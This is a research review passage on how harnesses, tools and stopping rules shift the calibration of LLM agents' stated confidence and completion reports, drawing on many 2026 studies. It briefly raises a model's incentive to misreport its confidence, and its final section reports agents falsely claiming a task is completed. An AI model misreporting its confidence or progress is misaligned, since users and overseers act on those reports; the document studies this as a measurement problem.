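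*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier answers change its later confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered five factual, five technical and five open-ended questions. In one condition, after its first answer to each question, the model received four neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", with the whole conversation kept in context. In a control condition, each model answered each question five times in separate conversations.

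Claude's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the conversation, a statistically significant change, although Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise. Nearly all of the fall came from open-ended questions, where Claude's confidence dropped by 9.4 points. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 0.7 points (2.6 on open-ended questions), which could be chance, and Gemini's barely changed. On factual questions, no model's confidence changed.

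The paper also reports that the conversations damaged calibration, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.2's ECE over the five turns was 0.36, 0.20, 0.48, 0.06 and 0.63. Gradual anchoring would not produce such swings. In the control condition, Gemini's ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.005 between the first and second repetition, which Harshavardhan calls natural improvement. But a model can't learn from a separate conversation it never sees. Noise in the scoring of open-ended answers, which the paper lists as a limitation, is a more likely cause. The experiment is some evidence that a model's own words can raise or lower its confidence, depending on the model. But it used only five open-ended questions per model and no tools, and it didn't measure how large the effect is in a long agent run.

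### How the question is put and what the answer triggers

The harness often determines when the agent is asked for an estimate and how the question is worded. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's estimates jumped at the end of the run, when both the prompt and the material changed. Timing can also change which runs are counted. On ALFWorld, for example, easy runs finish early, so the success rate is lower among the runs still going. A harness update that moved the question from an early step to a late one could therefore change both terms of the identity, even if the agent behaved the same way.

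Some harnesses also act on the agent's confidence estimate. In the first section's invented example, the agent had a mean confidence of 70% on ten bugs and succeeded on five. Suppose a new harness hands every task with an estimate below 50% to a person. That removes the two tasks at 30%, one of which the agent would have solved. Mean confidence on the remaining eight is 80% and the success rate is 50%, so the gap has grown from 20 to 30 percentage points although no estimate or outcome has changed. This filter would not break the calibration of an agent that was calibrated at every level of confidence, because 70% of its runs at 70% would still succeed.

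The harness's response to an estimate can also make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose an agent correctly estimates a 30% chance of success, and the harness responds to low estimates by allowing a second, independent attempt. If one success is enough, the chance of success rises to $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$. The estimate is still right for a single attempt but is 21 points too low for the final result the user sees. A model that can detect what depends on its estimate might also have an incentive to misreport it.

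### How much success changes between harnesses

Liu and Han's study gives the best available measure of how much a harness changes the success rate, because it includes reruns and compares whole products. On the 45 hardest repairs, none of the three harnesses led consistently across the seven models. Averaged over the models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

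Four of the models also attempted the larger set of repairs. No agent was asked to state its confidence, but if confidence stays fixed, the identity implies that a drop in the success rate increases the gap by the same amount. The table applies this to the measured success rates.

| Model | Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code to OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
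| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

*Change in the calibration gap, in percentage points, if stated confidence does not change.*

In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode and a Qwen model, and the largest differences are with Qwen3.8-27B, where OpenCode scores 8 to 9 points lower. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were less than 2 points apart on the larger task set. But on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a 14-point lead for OpenCode (90% interval 7 to 23).

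A swap of harness also reversed about as many individual outcomes as a rerun did: a median of 13% on the hardest tasks in both cases, against 26% for a swap of model. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. If a task's chance of success is $q_A$ in one harness and $q_B$ in the other, and the runs are independent, two runs in different harnesses disagree with probability $q_A(1-q_B) + q_B(1-q_A)$. Two runs in the same harness disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the swap rate leaves

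$$(q_A - q_B)^2$$

If the success rate on every task fell by 10 points, the share of reversed outcomes would therefore rise by only one point, which would be easy to miss. The difference in success rates is a better guide to calibration, while the share of reversed outcomes is more useful for ruling out a large reshuffling, in which the harness makes some tasks much easier and others much harder without changing the average.

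Outside coding, the direction of the effect also depended on the model. Lin, Cao and colleagues compared five models in their developers' harnesses and in Inspect, with three runs of each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did 4.4 points better in its developer's harness, while GLM-5.2 did 6.8 points worse. The other three models did 3 to 5 points better in their developers' harnesses, but those differences could be due to chance.

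### Why other comparisons found larger differences

Liu and Han cite several studies with much larger spreads. Scores varied by 23.8 points across six harnesses in one study, and by 27.4 points across five harnesses with the same model in another. In a third, a single harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

In the last comparison, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 software repairs. The paper's current version reports success rates of 19.3% with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out its patch as text in a format where a wrong line number or a missing newline can make the whole patch unusable. The benchmark could not apply 69% of these patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly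 and the benchmark software generated the patch, and less than 1.5% of the patches were unusable. Excluding attempts with unusable patches, the success rates were about 63% and 72%, so most of the difference came from how the patches were produced rather than how well the model repaired the bugs. The difference still matters for calibration, because an agent that judged only whether it had understood the bug would have been far too confident with the minimal adapter.

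With the full adapter, the best and worst of seven harnesses were still 24 points apart for Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points apart for each of the other two models. Zheng and colleagues ran everything three times, so noise is not the main reason for these gaps. GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, came last with all three models. Without it and its variant, the gaps shrink to about 4, 10 and 6 points, much closer to what Liu and Han found.

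The 23.8-point spread comes from Yao and colleagues. In the current version of their study, the seven harnesses' average scores across all models span only 6.6 points. Within single models, the range on general tasks is 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten, and 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B because of its trouble with Goose. They ran each combination only once, which adds noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that an unchanged agent's measured success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, with standard deviations above 1.5 points. If the scores of seven identical harnesses had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst would differ by about 4 points on average by chance alone.

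Leaderboard comparisons also don't hold conditions other than the harness fixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with the mini-SWE-agent harness and 49.6% with the Codex CLI harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Those scores come from public submissions, so the harness may not account for all of the roughly 16-point difference.

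But Liu and Han's setup probably makes harnesses look more alike than they are in everyday use. They chose three mature coding harnesses and gave them the same step limit. They also installed OpenCode's search program in advance, because OpenCode normally downloads it at first use, which fails without network access. Without that fix, OpenCode's success rate with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hardest tasks was 11 points lower, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

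### When confidence ignores the harness

Suppose that an agent is calibrated in mini-SWE-agent and gives the same estimates in every other harness. After most swaps between mature harnesses, its estimates would be off by a few points, far less than the 34 to 55 points by which the assessors in Kaddour and colleagues' study overestimated success. But Qwen3.8-27B would be overconfident by 9 points in OpenCode. On Yao and colleagues' tasks, moving it from OpenCode to Goose would lower its success rate by far more, 28 points if success means a score of at least 80 out of 100 and 15 points if it means full marks.

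An agent that tries to adjust its estimates for its harness could easily be less well calibrated than one that ignores the harness. Averaged over four models on the larger set of repairs, performance differed by only 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool. A model might reasonably expect to do worse with only one tool, but lowering its estimates by 10 points for that reason would have introduced an error of nearly 10 points.

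A fixed correction for each harness wouldn't work either. Subtracting 9 points from every estimate made in OpenCode would be about right for Qwen3.8-27B. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, so the same correction would make its estimates 11 points too low on the larger set of repairs and 23 points too low on the hardest ones.

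## What happens to stated confidence when the tools change?

The most direct test is to run the same model on the same tasks in two or more complete harnesses, ask it for a probability of success each time, and compare its answers with the outcomes. No published study seems to have set out to do this by October 2026, although a paper about something else could easily include such a comparison in its appendix. Most researchers have changed only one tool, usually web search. In their experiments, stated confidence changes with the tools, but accuracy often changes more, so calibration can improve even while the agent becomes more confident in its mistakes.

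### One model in two harnesses

Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *SMARTCAL*, came close to directly testing how a change of tools affects stated confidence. They ran three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, in two early tool frameworks. ART allowed up to ten steps with search, code generation and other tools, while DSP allowed three steps and offered only document retrieval. In one variant of each framework, the model also had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each use of a tool. With these scores, GPT-4 correctly answered 55% of the questions in the Mintaka dataset in ART and 36% in DSP. On the Entity Questions dataset, it did better in DSP, with 50.5% correct against 44.9% in ART.

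The gap between confidence and success could have stayed the same only if the confidence scores changed by as much as these success rates. But Shen and colleagues report calibration only for ART, and the scores measure confidence in the use of a tool rather than in the final answer.

Their results for GPT-3.5 show how such a comparison can mislead. On a third question set, PopQA, the model answered 40% correctly in DSP but only 6% in ART, where it refused most of the questions. Yet its ECE in ART was a near-perfect 0.010, the lowest in the study. The software recorded zero confidence when it found no confidence score in the output, so the refusals counted as wrong answers given with zero confidence, which ECE treats as perfect calibration. Shen and colleagues call this misleading.

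Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) also came close to testing whether stated confidence changes with the harness. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, they ran GPT-4.1 on 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with the answer choices removed. They used smolagents, a minimal harness in which the model calls tools by writing Python, and OAgents, which adds planning and memory. In smolagents, stated confidence was badly calibrated (ECE 0.454) and only slightly better than guessing at separating successes from failures (AUROC 0.593). But they used the second harness to test a separate calibrator, which predicts success from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words during the run. They report that the calibrator brought large gains in both harnesses. They draw no conclusion about whether the agent's own stated confidence shifted between the two, and one model on one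 benchmark would be weak evidence of a shift.

### Confidence with search and with code

The clearest experiment on tools comes from Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. They wanted to know whether tools always make a model overconfident or whether it depends on the tool. Their model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about three billion parameters, which they tested in three settings:

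- without tools, answering from memory;
- with the same weights and a prompt that told it to use a tool;
- with a tool and further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, so that it used the tool better.

The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. To compare confidence on identical questions, Xuan and colleagues took the set $W$ of questions that the model got wrong in all three settings and averaged the stated confidence $\hat{p}_i$ over them:

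$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} \hat{p}_i$$

MCIP stands for mean confidence on incorrect predictions, so lower is better. The table gives accuracy first and then MCIP.

| Questions | Tool | Without tools | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 15.5%; 0.879 | 34.3%; 0.901 | 43.1%; 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%; 0.859 | 22.4%; 0.911 | 27.4%; 0.967 |
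| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%; 0.968 | 4.4%; 0.915 | 18.2%; 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%; 0.968 | 5.8%; 0.904 | 19.8%; 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%; 0.971 | 48.6%; 0.913 | 77.0%; 0.890 |

(NQ is a set of general-knowledge questions. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and MATH-500 is an easier set of competition problems.)

The model became more confident in its wrong answers with search and less confident in them with code. Both changes, measured from the model without tools to the trained agent, were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues conclude that "evidence tools" such as search cause severe overconfidence, while "verification tools" such as a code interpreter reduce it.

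They attribute the difference to feedback. A Python interpreter often signals that something is wrong, through a syntax error or a crash, although code that runs can still produce a wrong answer. A search engine nearly always returns something, relevant or not, and the model can mistake a page that shares words with the question for evidence. On this account, the act of searching makes the model more confident, even when the results are poor. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues noticed that their models tended to give the same score, such as 80%, whenever they used the search tool. One could test the explanation by hiding the interpreter's error messages from the model and checking whether its confidence rises.

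### Why confidence on errors is not calibration

A perfectly calibrated agent can also become more confident in its errors. Suppose an agent without tools states 20% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 20 right. With search, it states 40% on each and gets 40 right. It is calibrated in both cases, but its confidence doubles on the questions it misses both times. A better tool should raise the agent's confidence even on questions it will miss, because it doesn't yet know which those are. MCIP counts only the questions on which the tool didn't help.

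Calculating the calibration gap requires the model's mean confidence over all questions, right and wrong. A rough substitute is its mean confidence on the shared errors minus its accuracy, assuming it was about as confident on the other questions. The estimates below are therefore inferences from the published figures, not results that Xuan and colleagues report. The last column is the ECE they report for the trained agents.

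| Questions | Tool | Without tools | Prompted | Trained | Reported ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 72 | 56 | 52 | 0.528 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 67 | 69 | 69 | 0.699 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 85 | 87 | 69 | 0.692 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 81 | 85 | 68 | 0.687 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 34 | 43 | 12 | 0.151 |

*Estimated calibration gap, in percentage points.*

For the trained agents, the estimates come within about three points of the reported ECE, so the assumption seems reasonable. Nothing comparable is available for the untrained model.

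On NQ, search probably made the model much better calibrated. Between the first and last settings, its accuracy rose by 28 points, while its confidence on shared errors rose by only 7. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so the trained agent's gap was at most 53 points. The model without tools could have had a gap that small only if its mean confidence over all questions was 68% or less, about 20 points below its confidence on questions it got wrong every time. That would be strange, because models usually state somewhat higher confidence when they are right. On HotpotQA, accuracy and confidence rose by similar amounts, so the gap probably stayed about the same or grew slightly.

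Code looks worse by this measure than by MCIP, at least without training. When Xuan and colleagues only prompted the model to use Python, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 15 points but its confidence on shared errors fell by only 6, so the gap between confidence and accuracy probably grew by about 9 points. The same happened on a smaller scale in both AIME sets. A three-billion-parameter model may be bad at solving problems with code before it is trained to, and this one didn't lower its confidence enough to match its fall in accuracy. After training, the gap shrank on all three sets, because accuracy rose while confidence on errors stayed below its original level.

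Training complicates the comparison further because it changes the model's weights, which a harness swap does not. Only the move from no tools to prompted tools also leaves the weights unchanged. In that comparison, confidence on shared errors rose by 2 and 5 points with search and fell by 5 to 6 points with code. These effects are smaller than the headline figures, and the significance tests that Xuan and colleagues describe are for the move to the trained agent.

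The effect of the tool is also hard to separate from the effect of the subject, because every test of search used factual questions and every test of code used mathematics. On the mathematics problems, the model already stated about 97% confidence on shared errors without tools, so its confidence could fall much further than it could rise. A better design would cross the two, for example by letting the model search textbooks for mathematical methods and write code to query a database of facts. Xuan and colleagues say that what happens at larger scale remains an open question, since the models across their paper ranged from three to seven billion parameters.

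### Changing only the search engine

A later experiment in the same paper comes closer to a change of harness, although Xuan and colleagues ran it to check a method for training better confidence. They trained search agents on a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018 and tested them with that copy on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. They then connected the agents to a commercial web search service and tested them on the same questions, with the same weights.

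| Agent trained to search, without calibration training | Accuracy, local Wikipedia | ECE, local Wikipedia | Accuracy, web search | Largest possible gap, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 0.610 | 76.2% | 24 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 0.441 | 70.3% | 30 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% | 0.287 | 85.3% | 15 points |

The last column follows from accuracy. An agent that is right 76.2% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 23.8 points on average, even if it always states 100%. Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error with the local copy was almost certainly overconfidence, and this limit means the swap must have removed most of it.

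Overconfidence was probably much lower with the web service, because the service contained the answer far more often than the other source did. Xuan and colleagues nonetheless describe the web service as the noisier source and blame noise for overconfidence in search agents. Replacing the web service with an old local index would raise overconfidence by just as much. An agent whose confidence suited the service would be overconfident by tens of points if it didn't adjust. In Liu and Han's comparison of mature coding harnesses, most swaps changed success by only a few points, so swapping the source an agent depends on can apparently matter much more than swapping the surrounding software.

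### Calibration in browsing agents

Xuan and colleagues trace the idea that search harms calibration to two benchmarks from 2025. BrowseComp is a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, and *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) is its Chinese counterpart. By their account, agents with tools had higher calibration error than models without tools on both benchmarks.

In the Chinese results, OpenAI's Deep Research answered 42.9% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 9%, while the other eight browsing products had calibration errors between 37% and 66% and answered at most 26% correctly. These products differ in model as well as harness, so the differences are weak evidence about the effect of browsing itself. Two pairs of products allow a more informative comparison. ByteDance's Doubao was right 18.7% of the time in its standard mode and 26.0% in its deep search mode,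 but its calibration error rose from 37% to 61%. If both errors consist entirely of overconfidence, mean confidence rose by about 31 points while accuracy rose by about 7. This is the pattern Xuan and colleagues describe, unless ByteDance used different models in the two modes.

DeepSeek's results suggest a different cause. Its R1 model answered more than 20% of the questions correctly without browsing, while DeepSeek's search product in "Deep Think" mode answered only 7.6% correctly, with a calibration error of 65%. If the product was running R1 at the time, as it probably was, browsing made the agent less accurate, but it remained confident.

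*BrowseConf* (2025), a newer study of BrowseComp, confirms the overconfidence but not its cause. When models stated a confidence of 90% to 94%, even the most accurate, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time. Stated confidence was still useful for ranking answers, since accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70% and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%. Matsnev found that success might fall slightly when an agent has to report its confidence, but there was no visible drop here. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.5% when asked for its confidence and 30.0% in its developer's own report. These results can't show that browsing caused the overconfidence, because BrowseComp is hard and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions with or without tools.

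Search can also help a model judge how confident experts are in a claim, if their confidence is on record. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models matched the experts' rating 48.7% of the time, and models with search matched it 89.3% of the time. This task is closer to looking up a fact than to judging one's own work. They also found that larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident, which bears more directly on harnesses because a harness can set how long a model reasons before it answers.

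### Forecasts with and without search

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) is a better-controlled experiment on search. It tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 150 outcomes from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events such as elections, economic figures and sports. Each model estimated the probability of each outcome at five points in the market's life, with and without web search, using the same prompt. The search tool returned only results from before the forecast date, and the models did not see the market price.

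A search tool can't change who wins an election, so the outcomes are the same in both conditions and any difference in scores must come from the stated probabilities. When an agent performs a task instead of forecasting an event, a tool can change the outcomes too.

Lee and colleagues compare each model's Brier score with that of the market price at the time:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{market}}}$$

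The score is positive if the model beat the market and zero if it did equally well. Search raised the score for all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59 overall. The gains were largest just before the markets closed, partly because recent news often settles the question by then, and partly because the formula divides by the market's own Brier score, which is very small at that point.

Search lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, and it lowered the scores of seven of the ten models on political questions. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on political questions without search (−0.005) but did much worse with it (−0.484), with a Brier score 48% higher than the market's. Search helped every model on economic and sports questions. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each subject has only 30 markets, so several of the declines could be due to chance.

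The results are evidence against the general claim that search makes stated probabilities worse, at least for models much larger than Qwen2.5-3B. But they don't show that search improves calibration, because the Brier score also rewards discrimination, and a model's score could improve while its probabilities remained too extreme. Forecasting an election also doesn't require the model to judge its own work. An agent might use search results well as evidence about the world and still overrate an answer it builds from them.

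### When tools fail silently or get in the way

An update can make a tool less reliable without changing its name or description. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) simulated this in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. Agents worked on scheduling tasks for 90 turns with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65. Agents could notice a change only through failed calls.

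Ye ran the test 16 times for each model and split every run into branches. After turn 40, the reliable group stayed the same in one branch and changed in another to a group that had never been reliable before. The table compares the share of turns with a completed task in these two branches after that point.

| Model | No change | Silent change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 11 points |
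| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 points |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 41 points |

Ye measured tool calls and completed tasks, not stated confidence. The last column shows how much an agent's calibration gap would have grown if it had kept stating the success rate that was right before the change. That is a worst case, because a calibrated agent would take failed calls into account.

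It is unclear whether these agents would have used it. GPT-5.5 did react to the change. It called all three groups in 51% of turns, compared with 16% when nothing had changed. That looks like doubt about which tools work, though nobody asked the model how confident it was. The other models more often left out the reliable group altogether. Ye also tried a prompt that told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. A score for how consistently an agent's calls went to the reliable group rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek, but only from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo and from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini. An agent that keeps calling broken tools after being told to switch may well keep its old estimate too, but choosing tools and stating probabilities are different tasks, and a model could be good at only one of them.

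Even a tool that works perfectly can reduce accuracy. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They asked each question once without tools and once with a tool from the same field that didn't help answer it, such as a lookup service for astronomical data. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool, but only 63.5% with the unnecessary one.

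The effect varied widely by model. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast barely changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 65.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 99.4% to 23.4%. Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of cases, so misuse of the tool can't explain most of its drop. In one example, it correctly named the anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available.

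Paturi and colleagues didn't ask for confidence either. A model that estimated its chance of success from the question's difficulty would correctly put it at about 98% without a tool. If it gave the same estimate with the tool present, it would be overconfident by about 35 points on average, and by about 75 for Flash-Lite. An estimate made after the answer might be much better, because a model that had just declined to answer could take that into account and give a low number.

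Small changes elsewhere in the context also affected the results. When the conversation already contained a successful call to the tool, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost, but lost 232 others. Some of these reversals are probably noise, because Paturi and colleagues ran each question only once per condition. A single sentence in the system prompt about the tool's scope had a clearer effect, raising Flash-Lite's success rate with the unnecessary tool from 23.4% to 64.4% on the same questions.

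## Can an agent's report that it has finished be trusted?

An agent that reports a finished task gives no confidence estimate, but users and software usually act as if it had given one of 100%. These reports are often false. In one experiment, changing the tools and who was responsible for the next step made false reports ten times as common, although the task was equally unfinished in both versions.

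### Reading "done" as 100%

If every completion report counts as a stated confidence of 100%, three of the measures from the first section become the same number. Write $D = 1$ if the agent reports completion and $Y = 1$ if the task succeeded. Over the runs with a report,

$$\text{gap} = \text{ECE} = \text{Brier} = 1 - \Pr(Y = 1 \mid D = 1)$$

which is the share of reports that are false. An agent that reports completion on 50 runs and succeeded on 35 of them is overconfident by 30 points.

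This reading can be unfair to the agent, which has to stop at some point and may have nothing left to try. Suppose that it has a calibrated probability of success $q$ and reports completion whenever $q$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Then

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid D = 1) = E[\,q \mid q \ge \tau\,] \ge \tau$$

If an agent reports that it has finished whenever it puts the probability of success at 60% or higher, up to 40% of its reports could be false even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In that case, the mistake is treating the report as certain.

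Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 normally end a run based on something the model generates. CAMEL looks for a fixed phrase in the model's text. The OpenAI and Claude agent toolkits stop when the model replies without calling a tool, and smolagents stops when it calls a tool for final answers. Three frameworks use rules in their own code, and the last one's documentation doesn't specify how a normal run ends. The researchers chose well-known frameworks rather than a random sample, so the count is only a rough guide to common practice. Relying on the model's signal is attractive because it works for any task, while a rule that checks the actual result has to be written separately for each one.

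A harness can also record a completion that the agent never claimed. The OpenHands source code sets a run's status to "finished" when the agent replies with text and no tool call, and it defines that status as having completed the task. A coding agent that stopped to say it couldn't find the right file would also get that status, although OpenHands has a separate one for agents that are stuck.

### Progress reports during a task

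Wang and colleagues tested when such signals are reliable by adding one instruction to τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. The state doesn't show whether an agent has gathered enough information, so they accepted either of the first two tags before the state first changed.

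Eleven models attempted all of the telecom tasks. Seven of them tagged at least 93% of their messages, and the other four tagged no more than about 10%. Claude Opus 5 attempted slightly fewer tasks. The table shows how often the tags were right for six of the models that usually tagged their messages.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
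| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 94.7% | 63.6% |

*Share of messages with the correct stage tag. The figures for Sol and Astra ignore the formatting problem described below.*

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always tagged their progress incorrectly in the middle of a task, usually by reporting too little. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the task had already passed, and 10% to 18% were premature claims of completion. So at most about 17% of GPT-4.1's mid-task tags were false claims of completion.

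Astra also erred toward caution after completion, when every wrong tag named an earlier stage. It never reported completion at the 18 checkpoints after it had handed a customer over to a human, as some tasks required, or at 42 others where the customer hadn't yet said anything like "it works now". It reported completion at 65 of the remaining 75. Astra may have taken "completed" to mean the customer's problem was solved, which is stricter than the benchmark's definition. A harness that waited for Astra's completion tag would often keep running after the work was done, but it would rarely stop too soon.

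Astra's results also show that an update to a harness's parser could make an agent's reports seem much more reliable even if the model stayed the same. Astra wrapped all 1,091 of its replies in JSON, a format for structured data, but the study's standard parser expected a bare tag at the end of the message, so it scored Astra at 0% at every stage. After the researchers removed the wrapper, the same replies scored 99.6%, 100% and 48.1%. Sol wrapped about a third of its replies, and removing the wrapper raised its mid-task score from 28.6% to 42.3%.

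### Missing reports in scripted tasks

In a real conversation, the stage of the task, the length of the history and the available actions all change together. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a test with 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. The earlier turns, including the assistant's, are fixed text, so every model gets the same history. Each model continues every scenario from five points. At four it should give a tagged report, and at the other it should call a tool without a report.

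Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported more reliably at the end of a task than before it, by 29 to 89 points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave a correct report 98% of the time at the end, but only 3% of the time after the first of two steps. The exception was GPT-5.5, which reported correctly 54% of the time at the end and 50% on average before it. Claude Opus 5, tested later, scored 98.8% on finished tasks here and 63.6% in the telecom conversations, so its caution in those conversations is not a fixed trait.

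The typical error also differed. In the telecom conversations, models with poor mid-task scores mostly gave the wrong tag. In StageIF, they more often left the tag out or called the next tool when they should have reported. For the six models with a clear drop, telling the model the true stage closed at most about a sixth of the difference. These models evidently had trouble reporting at the right moment, whether or not they knew what the report should contain.

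False claims of completion were harder to correct than missing reports. When a model had left out its tag, the researchers often got the right answer by asking separately about the current stage. When six models had wrongly reported completion, the researchers repeated the question 820 times and got "completed" every time. Deleting the earlier false tag from the history raised the share of correct answers to at most 0.6%, so the models weren't simply repeating a word they had already used.

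A missing report can make a run fail if the harness depends on it. In a further experiment, eight models attempted 12 scripted tasks, six times each, under different stopping rules. One harness ended the run if a required tag was missing or if the tag claimed completion. Another had no tags and paused whenever the model replied without calling a tool. The models completed 40.8% of tasks in the first harness and 53.8% in the second (95% interval for the difference, 7 to 19 points). Missing tags ended 22.7% of runs in the first harness, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%. In the second harness, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent replied when it should have acted.

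The effect varied greatly between models. Out of 72 runs per harness, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 2 in the harness with tags and 51 in the other, while the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B completed 50 with tags and 32 in the other. The harnesses had different prompts as well as different stopping rules, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the stopping rule.

### The same progress in a different context

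The most direct evidence on harnesses comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues held the task's progress fixed and changed the tools and information available to the agent. For example, a user might want to move a meeting and notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting but hasn't notified anyone, so the correct report is "partly done". In one version, the agent still has the tool for the second step and is responsible for it. In the other, the tool is gone and a data field indicates that another system will handle the step.

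Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses. Increases in individual models ranged from 9 to 88 percentage points. Reports of any kind also rose, from 30.7% to 75.8%, and 85% of the reports in the second version claimed completion.

Wang and colleagues warn that a model might take "completed" to mean "nothing is left for me to do". In that sense the report is true, and the agent isn't mistaken about the meeting. But the harness still shouldn't close the task, because nobody has notified the participants yet.

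A follow-up separated the changes. It varied three things independently, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ versions: whether the tool was available, whether this assistant or another system was responsible, and whether the feedback suggested that the problem was solved or still open. If $m(t, r, c)$ is the rate of false completion for one model, with $t = 1$ when the tool is missing and $r$ and $c$ standing for responsibility and the feedback cue, the effect of removing the tool is the average of four differences:

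$$\delta_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{r,c} \left[\, m(1, r, c) - m(0, r, c) \,\right]$$

Removing the tool made false completion more common in all eight models tested, under each of three wordings. It also made correct reports more common, by 0.3 to 18.7 points, because the models gave more reports and some of the extra ones were right. Making another system responsible also increased false completion, but it made correct reports more common in some models and less common in others. The feedback cue had no consistent effect.

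Ordinary harness updates make similar changes. A developer might remove a tool for security reasons, or give the last step to a second agent. Either update could make reports of "completed" more frequent without any more work getting done.

### Where the agent's evidence comes from

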